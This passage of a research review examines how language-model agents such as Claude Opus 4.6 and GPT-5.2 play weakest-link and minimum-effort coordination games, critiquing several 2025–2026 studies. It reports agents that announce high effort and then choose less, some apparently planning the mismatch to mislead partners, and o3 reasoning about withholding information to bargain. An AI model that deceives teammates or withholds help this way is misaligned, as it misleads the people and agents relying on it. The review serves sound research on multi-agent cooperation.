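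Separating the effects of six games and several measures of ability is also hard with so few models. In the earlier analysis, taking one standard deviation more from the shared pool was associated with a 0.83 rise in quality, while the same increase in a version where players could punish one another was associated with a 0.63 fall. These changes are implausibly large on a scale from 0 to 1, most likely because models behaved so similarly in the two versions that the analysis could not separate their effects.

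Even a stable association would not show that high effort in the game causes better reports. A model that reads instructions carefully may choose 10 because the prompt describes it as best for everyone, and may also include the findings that a report needs. The researchers control for scores on an instruction-following test, but no single test measures everything that makes a model capable. They describe their result as a predictive association, not proof of cause.

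The report-writing task also lacks the central risk of the weakest-link game. An agent in these teams gives up nothing of its own by making an effort, so it loses nothing if a teammate does poor work. The work also runs mainly in one direction, from data to report, although teams can ask earlier teams to redo something. One-way dependence made high effort easy for people in the Sydney experiment.

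One way to test whether cooperation causes better reports is to change how a model cooperates and see whether its reports improve. Theory-of-mind prompting is a rough version of this test. It brought models closer to the best outcome in the games, but it had no clear effect on the accuracy or quality of their reports and did not noticeably change how work passed between the teams. This is only weak evidence against a causal link, because the change in the games was small and may not have included the weakest-link game.

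## Language-model agents that announce their effort first, 2026

Language-model agents that work together usually exchange messages first, and messages help people in minimum-effort games. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents announce an effort before choosing one. Groups of five Claude Opus 4.6 agents matched their announcements and chose the highest effort in every round. Groups of GPT-5.2 agents also mostly matched their announcements after the first round, but earned only about an eighth of what they could have.

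The researchers tested these two models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Five agents played together for ten rounds, and the researchers ran each combination of models 20 times. Each agent chose a whole-number effort from 0 to 5 and earned

payoff = 3 × (group minimum) − 2 × (own effort)

If all five agents choose the same effort, each earns that number, so 5 is the best possible result. An agent that chooses 0 always earns 0, and one that chooses 5 while another chooses 0 loses 10. The cost ratio is two thirds, higher than in the 1990 game. Choosing 5 is better than choosing 0 only if an agent is more than two thirds sure that all four others will choose 5, which means being about 90 percent sure of each one.

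### A round in four steps

Each agent first writes a private plan for what effort to choose, what to announce and how to react to the others. The agents then announce their efforts one after another in a fixed order, each with a short message, so later speakers know what earlier ones have announced. After all five have spoken, each agent sees its own plan and everyone's announcements, and chooses its actual effort.

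After the round, the agents learn what everyone announced, chose and earned. Each then writes a sentence or two about every other agent and gives it a trust score from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means the other agent will definitely lie or defect, 3 means uncertain, and 5 means it reliably follows through. The score therefore mainly measures trust in announcements. An agent that always announces 0 and then chooses 0 deserves a 5, although nobody in its group can earn anything.

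In the published prompts, these scores and comments are the only record of earlier rounds that an agent has when it makes its next plan. If it wrote only that a partner keeps its word, it starts the next round without knowing what effort that partner chose. The prompts also omit the number of rounds, and the first-round prompts don't mention later ones. An agent therefore has no stated reason at the start to choose high effort in the hope that others will follow. The rules also don't identify the best outcome for everyone, unlike the standard instructions in Kumar and colleagues' ten-player game.

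### Groups of one model

| Model | Average payoff | Highest payoff of any agent | Announcements broken | Average trust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.00 | 5 | 0% | 4.99 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.44 | 4 | 25% | 3.69 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.62 | 3 | 15% | 3.74 |

The highest payoff any agent earned equals the highest minimum effort any group reached, because the agent with the lowest effort wastes no effort and earns exactly the group minimum, and nobody can earn more. In 200 rounds, the GPT-5.2 groups never had a minimum above 3, and the Llama groups never reached a minimum of 5.

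Shi and colleagues don't report the efforts or minimums, so it's unclear how the GPT-5.2 groups lost so much. An average payoff of 0.62 could come from agents that mostly agreed on an effort of 0 or 1. It could also come from groups with a minimum of 2 whose members chose, on average, about 0.7 units above that.

All 20 Claude groups chose the highest effort in every round. Only one of the eight groups of people in Blume and Ortmann's experiment did so, although they needed about the same confidence in one another. But Claude had an easier task because copies of one model are likely to choose alike, so its 20 perfect runs are weaker evidence than 20 successes by different groups of people would be.

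Claude was less honest in the same researchers' public goods game, where every Claude agent announced a contribution in the first round and then gave nothing. The difference fits the theory of cheap talk, in which a promise of high effort is self-committing (a player who expects to be believed does best by keeping it) and a promise to contribute to a public good is not.

### More honesty, little more money

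The GPT-5.2 and Llama agents broke most of their announcements in the first round and few in the last.

| Round | GPT-5.2: announcements broken | GPT-5.2: average payoff | Llama: announcements broken | Llama: average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 0.38 | 72% | 2.08 |
| 2 | 19% | 0.60 | 52% | 2.76 |
| 4 | 1% | 0.64 | 19% | 1.81 |
| 6 | 10% | 0.80 | 14% | 2.55 |
| 8 | 7% | 0.72 | 17% | 2.77 |
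| 10 | 11% | 0.64 | 10% | 2.65 |

GPT-5.2's payoff rose by only about a quarter of a point over the ten rounds, out of a possible five. Most likely, the agents learned to announce the effort they were going to choose, but that effort was low.

The trust scores fit this account. GPT-5.2 agents rated one another 3.74 on average, close to "probably trustworthy". Llama agents gave almost the same rating but earned four times as much. So agents can evidently believe one another's announcements and still stay stuck at low effort.

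Something similar happened when the researchers tested the diner's dilemma, in which a group splits a restaurant bill equally and each diner gains by ordering the expensive dish. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, every agent kept ordering the expensive dish and earning the same amount, but their trust scores rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 because they stopped announcing that they would order the cheap one. Shi and colleagues conclude that the scores reflect how reliable the announcements are, not how well the group does.

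The remaining broken announcements may also have discouraged high effort. Suppose all five agents announce 5, and each has an 11 percent chance of choosing 0 instead, the rate at which GPT-5.2 broke its announcements in the last round. The chance that all four of an agent's partners choose 5 is 63 percent, just below the two thirds needed to make choosing 5 worthwhile. At the eighth round's rate of 7 percent, the chance is 75 percent, which is high enough. These calculations may overstate the risk, since an agent that breaks its announcement may choose 4 instead of 0. By the later rounds, GPT-5.2 kept to its announcements about often enough to make high effort a reasonable gamble if everyone had announced it.

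### Why agents break their word

Breaking an announcement in this game need not hurt anyone. If an agent announces 5 and then hears another announce 2, its best reply is to choose 2. Switching saves the agent three units of effort and leaves the group minimum unchanged, but the researchers still count it as a broken commitment.

In a companion study, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in a single round of the same game, in groups of three to five. They assigned each agent's announcement and told it what the others had announced. GPT-5 departed from its assigned announcement in 83 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 50 percent. Every one of these departures would have raised the agent's own payoff without lowering the group minimum if the others did as they had announced.

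The figure of 83 percent is what to expect from an agent that always matches the lowest announcement it hears. Its own announcement and the lowest among the others can each take six values, and the two differ in 30 of the 36 combinations. Qwen3 30B, a small model, broke its word least often, in only 3 to 6 percent of cases, but it also passed up a harmless gain most often, in about 80 percent.

The researchers argue that models that depart from assigned announcements would probably depart from their own as well. The weakest-link results give this only limited support. GPT-5.2 broke 15 percent of the announcements it wrote itself, while GPT-5 broke 83 percent of those it was assigned. Besides the difference between the models, a simpler reason for the gap is that an agent writing its own announcement can announce the effort it expects to choose, while an assigned announcement usually differs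 from the best reply.

Some broken announcements look intentional. In the one-model groups of the ten-round study, about three quarters of the announcements that GPT-5.2 and Llama broke had already differed from the agent's private plan. For example, an agent that plans to choose 2 might announce 5 to keep the others from going below 2, which is the kind of promise Aumann warned about.

But the private plans are weak evidence of intent. The planning prompt has the agent state separately what it will do and what it will say, which may suggest that the two should differ. Later prompts include the plan, which makes the agent more likely to follow it. Shi and colleagues warn that a plan is only more text from the model and may not reflect the process that produced the action.

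Their definition of a planned break is also unclear. In the text, a break counts as planned only if the agent's final effort matches its plan. Their formula counts a break as planned whenever the announcement differed from the plan, so it would include an agent that plans 2, announces 5 and chooses 3. The two definitions agree in games with only two choices but can differ in this one.

### One different agent in a group of five

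Developers often combine models from different companies, so the researchers also tested groups in which one agent ran on one model and the other four ran on another. The single agent spoke either first or last. The table gives the average payoff of all five agents.

| Different agent | Other four agents | Different agent speaks first | Different agent speaks last | All five the same as the majority |
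|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Claude | 3.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Llama | Claude | 3.7 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| Claude | Llama | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | Llama | 1.7 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Claude | GPT-5.2 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Llama | GPT-5.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

A single GPT-5.2 agent that spoke first cut the payoff of a Claude group by almost a quarter. The GPT-5.2 agent earned 3.8 when it spoke first and 4.8 when it spoke last, far more than it would have earned among its own copies. It could evidently choose high effort when grouped with Claude agents.

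Shi and colleagues measure exploitation by the payoff gap between the two models in a group, and they describe the gaps in the weakest-link game as minimal. The gap between GPT-5.2 and the four Claude agents was only 0.05 or 0.06. However, this measure misses most of the harm. Everyone in a group gets the same reward for the minimum, so the payoffs of two members differ only by the cost of their efforts:

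difference in payoff = 2 × (difference in effort)

The agent with the higher effort earns less. The difference in earnings stays small whenever the members choose similar efforts, even if one member's low effort has reduced everyone's earnings.

The GPT-5.2 agent earned slightly less than the Claude agents on average, so its average effort must have been slightly higher. The agents had all lowered their effort together.

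The speaking order may explain this. If GPT-5.2 sometimes announced a low number when it spoke first, the Claude agents may have announced the same number and kept to it. When GPT-5.2 spoke last, it had already heard four announcements, most of them probably high, and could match them. In both positions, its effort was consistent with the Claude agents' announcements at least 99 percent of the time. This explanation is an inference, because the researchers don't report which numbers the agents announced.

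A good opening announcement may also help a little. Groups of GPT-5.2 earned 1.5 when a Claude agent spoke first, compared with 0.8 when it spoke last. Any improvement must come from the Claude agent's effect on the other four. The pattern did not hold in Llama groups, where a Claude agent made almost no difference in either position and a GPT-5.2 agent did more damage when it spoke last. With 20 runs per combination and no measure of how much the runs varied, the smaller differences may be due to chance.

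Claude's honesty also depended on which models it played with. When it spoke first to four GPT-5.2 agents, it broke 60 percent of its announcements. Its final effort was consistent with theirs 91 percent of the time, so it probably announced high effort and then lowered its effort after the others announced less. But that can't be the whole explanation, because in 57 percent of these cases its announcement already differed from its private plan. A model that does what it announces when tested with copies of itself may not do so in a mixed team.

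Trust scores were again a poor guide to earnings. When one GPT-5.2 agent announced its effort first to four Llama agents, the two models gave each other average trust scores of about 4.6 and 4.7 in the last five rounds, but the group earned only 1.7 over the whole game.

The researchers also tested groups of five in which the second and fourth agents used one model and the other three used another. These results are hard to believe as printed. Two GPT-5.2 agents with three Claude agents earned about 0.6 on average, while three GPT-5.2 agents with two Claude agents earned about 2.0. Replacing a GPT-5.2 agent with a Claude agent would make the group much worse off, which is the opposite of what the other results suggest.

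One possible cause is that some labels are swapped. In another of the games, agents decide whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable only if fewer than half of them go. With one GPT-5.2 agent in the group, the Llama majority broke 98 percent of its announcements. With two GPT-5.2 agents, the published table lists 43 percent for the Llama majority and 93 percent for GPT-5.2, which swapped labels would explain. The two-agent results for the weakest-link game are therefore not safe to use until someone checks them against the original data.

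### Comparisons still to make

Every group in the study made announcements, so the results can't show whether announcements helped. Claude might have chosen 5 without them. GPT-5.2 might have done even worse without them, or better if no one had been able to announce a low number. Communication could make a large difference. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), models from the same family cooperated 52 percent of the time in a stag hunt without messages, and every time when they could send one word.

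The study also used only one cost of effort. If GPT-5.2 held back because high effort was risky, a lower cost should raise its effort, as it does with people. If it chose low numbers out of habit, the cost should make little difference. Running the game at two costs would help separate these explanations.

Newer models have since replaced the three in the study, but no one appears to have published the same weakest-link test with any of them. Cost is unlikely to be the reason, since the researchers estimate that all six games cost about $1,685 in model usage fees, and the weakest-link game made up a sixth of the runs.

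### People who know that others may use AI

There also seems to be no published weakest-link experiment in which people and language-model agents choose efforts in the same group. The closest is Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, in which the AI could give advice but all the players were people. Each member of a group of four divided 20 hours between a private project and a joint one. An hour on the private project earned one coin. The joint project paid every member 1.6 coins for each hour put in by the member who contributed least. A player had to be about 85 percent sure that each of the other three would put all 20 hours into the joint project before doing the same had a higher expected payoff than putting them all into the private one.

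The researchers compared two sets of players who were not allowed to use AI themselves. Those who knew that nobody in their group could use it gave 12.6 hours on average to the joint project. Those who had heard that other members might use it gave 10.4 hours, about 18 percent less. (The paper puts the fall at 21 percent, but this divides the difference by the lower figure.)

Players expected less effort from those who could get AI advice. Atella-Suri and Kube had thought players might expect more, since the advice could help people understand the game. The players also stated how much effort they would make for each possible minimum among the others, and these answers hardly changed. They were apparently as willing as before to match high effort but less confident that others would make it.

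The experiment had only one round, so players could not learn whether their doubts were justified. They had also just played a public goods game under the same conditions. The possibility of AI use lowered contributions in that game, and some of that pessimism may have carried over.

Studies of mixed groups in other games have found different responses to an AI member. Atella-Suri and Kube describe a 2025 experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which automated co-workers made teams perform worse and coordinate less well, even though the AI was better at the job than the people. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) put three people and one programmed agent in a ten-round public goods game. Cooperation depended on how the group behaved, not on whether people thought the fourth member was human. A weakest-link game would be a harder test, because a player who doubts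 only the AI member already has a reason to choose low effort.

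## Language models in related coordination games, 2025 to 2026

Groups of Claude Opus 4.6 agents chose the highest effort in every round of the minimum-effort game, while groups of GPT-5.2 agents earned very little under the same rules. The two direct tests of language models don't show why models differ so much. Some models may coordinate better with copies of themselves, be more cautious, learn more slowly from earlier rounds, or fail to do what is plainly best for the group. Researchers have tested behavior related to all four possibilities, but in other games.

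### Playing with copies

In the 1990 game, a player who is certain that the others will all choose whatever it chooses should choose 7, because it only has to compare the seven outcomes in which everyone chooses the same effort, and 7 is the best of them. Douglas Hofstadter described this kind of reasoning in 1983 and called it superrationality.

The argument is controversial in the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player earns more by betraying the other, whatever the other does. In the minimum-effort game, a player who is sure that its copies will choose 7 earns the most by choosing 7 too, so it gives up nothing by following the argument and needs it only to select one of the seven equilibria.

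Some AI agents seem to reason this way even in the prisoner's dilemma. *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models* (Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea, 2026) describes an experiment by Meulemans and colleagues in which agents cooperated with similar partners in a single round. The explanation offered is that considering an action also changed an agent's prediction of what its partner would do.

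Copies of the same model don't always give the same answer, because a model's output is partly random. In a group of ten with a cost ratio of one half, high effort has a lower expected payoff than low effort if each copy randomly chooses the lowest effort more than about 7 percent of the time. Copies can also agree on low effort as easily as on high effort.

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that the other players were running the same model, then had them play each game once without talking. Scores can range from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best. A score of 0 matches the worst equilibrium in which all players behave alike, which in a stag hunt means that both play safe.

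Most models did well in most two-player games. In the stag hunt, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86, and two small open-weight models, Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B, scored between 0.7 and 0.9. Copies of the same model did worst in the game that required them to choose different actions. Several open-weight models scored below −0.5 in it because their copies tended to make the same choice. That tendency would be an advantage in the weakest-link game.

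The researchers then divided four to six copies into two teams, with payoffs that depended on how many members of each team chose each action. With two actions, most models scored below 0 in half of the six games. With three actions, nearly all models scored below 0 in nearly every game. Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that teammates' choices are harder to predict because they can split in so many ways. A team of three can split in four ways between two actions and in ten ways among three, so two such teams can produce 16 combinations with two actions and 100 with three.

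The poor results don't show that copies would fail in a large weakest-link group. They come only from models with at most 14 billion parameters, because Sinishaw and colleagues left the two most advanced models out of the team games to save money. Copies also did best in the team game most like the weakest-link game, in which both teams earned a reward only if each had enough members choosing the right action. Every model scored above 0 with two actions, though scores fell to between −0.02 and 0.24 with three. Unlike in the weakest-link game, where one member can always lower the group minimum, a team may still reach its target if one member holds back.

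### Options that stand out

Copies may also agree without reasoning about one another, because the same option stands out to all of them. Game theorists call such an option a focal point. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Players had to choose the same option as an unseen partner, and the options usually had equal payoffs.

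The researchers measured agreement by multiplying the chance that two randomly chosen players pick the same option by the number of options. With five options, random choice scores about 1 and full agreement scores 5. On the Nottingham questions, people averaged 2.18, Llama models paired with other Llamas averaged 2.50, and Qwen models paired with other Qwens averaged 2.14. When the researchers pooled different model families, agreement was clearly lower than among people. Sharing a family seems to help, even when the models are not exact copies.

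When one question offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, most people trying to match a partner chose Florida. The models tended to choose whichever option came first, even though the researchers had shuffled the order. Longer reasoning did not help. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, often wrote a long explanation and then picked the first option.

A habit of picking the largest number would work the same way in a weakest-link game, as it may have for the smallest models in Kumar and colleagues' experiment. But the matching questions have no safe choice, so they can't show whether a model would choose high effort when doing so is risky.

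### Caution

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models in 38 games, including two versions of the stag hunt, the two-player relative of the minimum-effort game.

| Own choice | Standard: partner hunts stag | Standard: partner hunts hare | Risky: partner hunts stag | Risky: partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
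| Hare | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Let P be the chance that the partner hunts stag. In a single round of the standard version, hunting stag pays on average when

4P > 3P + 2(1 − P)

which simplifies to P > 2/3. In the risky version the condition is

5P > 4P + 3(1 − P)

which simplifies to P > 3/4. The standard threshold is the same as in Shi and colleagues' weakest-link game, but a stag hunter has to be sure of only one partner instead of four. Hunting hare also pays more when the partner hunts stag, whereas the safe choice in a minimum-effort game pays the same whatever the others do.

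Affonso tested nine frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6, only against fixed strategies, with one trial of each. The models had similar coordination rates, from 62 to 85 percent, but this doesn't show that they were equally cautious. A cautious model should hunt stag less often, especially in the risky version, and Affonso doesn't report how often each model hunted stag. The coordination rates count any round in which both players made the same choice, so two hare hunters score as well as two stag hunters. The rates also pool the stag hunts with four other games.

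The models differed far more in games such as the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, where GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5 percent. GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, the closest relatives of GPT-5.2 in the study, cooperated 23 and 48 percent of the time. These differences may not explain the weakest-link results, because cooperating in most of these games means giving up money, while choosing high effort in a weakest-link game means taking a risk. Claude Opus 4.6's willingness to cooperate also depends on the setting, since it contributed nothing in Shi and colleagues' public goods game.

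Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in the first round of every one of Affonso's ten-round cooperation games, which may be a more useful clue to how it would play the weakest-link game. A model that also starts with high effort there avoids the low first-round minimum that lowers effort in so many groups of people.

Ferraz and colleagues tested four open-weight models in single rounds of 144 two-player games. In each game, both players rank the four outcomes from 1 to 4, and the ranks serve as payoffs. Eighteen of the games have two equilibria. In nine of these, both players prefer the same equilibrium, and in the other nine they prefer different ones.

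Across these 18 games, two versions of Qwen2.5 and one of Llama 3.1 coordinated in 17 to 33 percent of pairings. GPT-OSS-120B, which reasons before answering, coordinated in 44 to 56 percent, and people in 47 to 53 percent. If these figures count either equilibrium as a success, two players tossing coins would coordinate half the time. GPT-OSS-120B and people did better when one equilibrium was best for both players, which is more informative than their overall rates.

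The Qwen and Llama models chose much as if their partner were picking at random. In a stag hunt with ranked payoffs, two stag hunters get 4 each and two hare hunters get 2 each. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter gets 1. Both choices average 2.5 against a random partner, so a model that treats its partner as random has no reason to prefer either. Ferraz and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could detect from the models' internal activity which action favoured the model itself, but did no better than chance at detecting which action favoured the partner. The models' poor coordination therefore seems to come less from caution than from a failure to account for the partner's incentives.

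In Kumar and colleagues' ten-player game, a player who expected the others to choose at random would choose zero effort, because all nine would choose at least 1 only 42 percent of the time. Most models averaged high effort, so they probably weren't reasoning this way and may have been following the hint about the best outcome.

A prompt can easily change how cautiously models choose. When Ferraz and colleagues told the models to choose the option with the best worst case, choice rates shifted by an average of 33 percentage points in games where that rule singles out one option, though not always in the expected direction. Giving the same instruction in a weakest-link game would help show how much caution matters there.

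### Learning from earlier rounds

A group can recover from a bad start only if its members respond well to what has happened. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Machines Meet Each Other*, studied this with 50 GPT-5 agents who decided whether to join an activity that becomes more valuable as more people join. An agent's payoff from joining was

payoff = own value + β × (number of others who join) − price

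where β measures how much each extra participant matters. The agents had different values, from 0 to 49, and predicted how many would join. Only one number of participants is consistent with everyone predicting correctly, so the agents did not face the minimum-effort game's problem of choosing among several equilibria.

Without history, the typical error was 6.7 participants when β was 0.25 and 14.0 when it was 0.75. The next table shows the error when agents could see earlier rounds.

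| Price path | β = 0.25: shortest history | β = 0.25: longest history | β = 0.75: shortest history | β = 0.75: longest history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising steadily | 6.2 | 2.2 | 11.1 | 5.2 |
| Falling steadily | 9.0 | 2.5 | 17.2 | 5.0 |
| Swinging less each round | 15.9 | 6.5 | 18.7 | 13.9 |
| Swinging more each round | 17.2 | 4.3 | 18.7 | 9.1 |

Longer histories reduced the error on every price path, and errors were smallest with long histories of steadily moving prices. With irregular prices, a short history was worse than none. The agents may have relied more on extending trends than on working out what the others would do. If so, they could expect a steadily falling group minimum to keep falling. Liu and colleagues compared the agents only with economic theory, so people might make similar errors.

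*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) directly compares language models with people in a game where each player picks a number and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round, the players learn whether their total was too high or too low, and in half of the games they also learn by how much. The table shows the average number of rounds that groups needed when they learned the exact error. The models reasoned step by step, and a game unsolved after 15 rounds counts as 15.

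| Players | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 9.0 | 10.3 |
| 4 to 7 | 8.7 | 8.4 | 13.7 | 14.6 |
| 10 to 17 | 11.1 | 12.0 | 15.0 | 14.8 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 performed nearly as well as people, but the other two models did much worse. Groups of people needed an average of 0.57 fewer rounds with each new game of this kind, but most models showed no clear improvement, and Gemini got worse.

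One reason is that the models overreacted. If three copies learn that their total is 30 too low and each adds 30, the new total is 60 too high. On average, groups of people corrected about 77 percent of the error, while groups of models corrected about 139 percent. Some people also made the task easier by keeping the same number for a whole game. In groups of ten or more, 19 percent of people did this, but no model did.

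Identical reactions do less harm in the weakest-link game, where everyone should end up at the same effort. But to lead a group upward, a player has to hold a high effort while the others catch up, which a model that changes its choice every round can't do. Maini and colleagues reduced this switching by training a Qwen model to keep its number more often. Groups of moderately steady versions often solved more games than groups of very changeable or very steady ones.

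Weak learning could help explain why GPT-5.2's earnings hardly rose over ten rounds. But the GPT-5.2 agents may also have lacked the information they needed, because in Shi and colleagues' study they had only their own brief notes on earlier rounds, while Maini and colleagues' models saw the full history.

### When helping is free

Some capable models fail to help their group even when helping costs them nothing. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) had ten copies of a model work on tasks that required information held by other copies, and instructed them to maximise the group's total revenue. The copies could request information and send it for free, but each earned revenue only from its own tasks, so it gained nothing directly by helping.

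To find out why groups fell short, the researchers automated each side of the exchange in turn. The table shows completed tasks as a share of the number that perfect play would achieve.

| Model | Normal play | Automatic requests | Automatic replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

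OpenAI's o3 did nearly perfectly when others' replies were automatic, so it could evidently do the tasks, but it did badly when it had to answer requests itself. In 39 percent of its private reasoning, it wrote about withholding information or using it to bargain, something Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did.

Yadav and colleagues also attribute o3-mini's low score with automatic requests to unwillingness, but that is less convincing because o3-mini answered about 95 percent of requests in normal play. Its output fell by two thirds when the requests became automatic, so it may have had trouble handling the number of messages.

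A small bonus for sharing nearly tripled o3's output, to about half of what perfect play would achieve. In the weakest-link game, effort already brings a reward of this kind, because every member earns more when the minimum rises. A model that withholds help when it has nothing to gain might therefore still choose high effort.

### Which causes have support

There is good evidence that models of the same kind often agree without talking. This helps explain how ten copies can coordinate in a game where ten strangers fail to, but not why copies of one model settle on higher effort than copies of another. Claude may have chosen high effort by reasoning about its copies, but this is only a guess, because a simple preference for the best joint outcome would have produced the same choices.

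Evidence suggests that several models learn poorly, but poor learning can't explain why Claude succeeded from the first round. At most, it explains why the GPT-5.2 groups didn't recover.

Strong evidence from a different kind of game supports unwillingness to help as an explanation for o3's behavior. That explanation is less likely for GPT-5.2, because a single GPT-5.2 agent chose high effort when grouped with four Claude agents. Its low effort among its own copies probably depended on what it expected from them.

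Caution is therefore the most plausible explanation for GPT-5.2's behavior, but this is still a guess because none of these studies measured how confident the model had to be before it took the risk. The clearest test would be to make effort free, as Van Huyck and colleagues did with their students in 1990.
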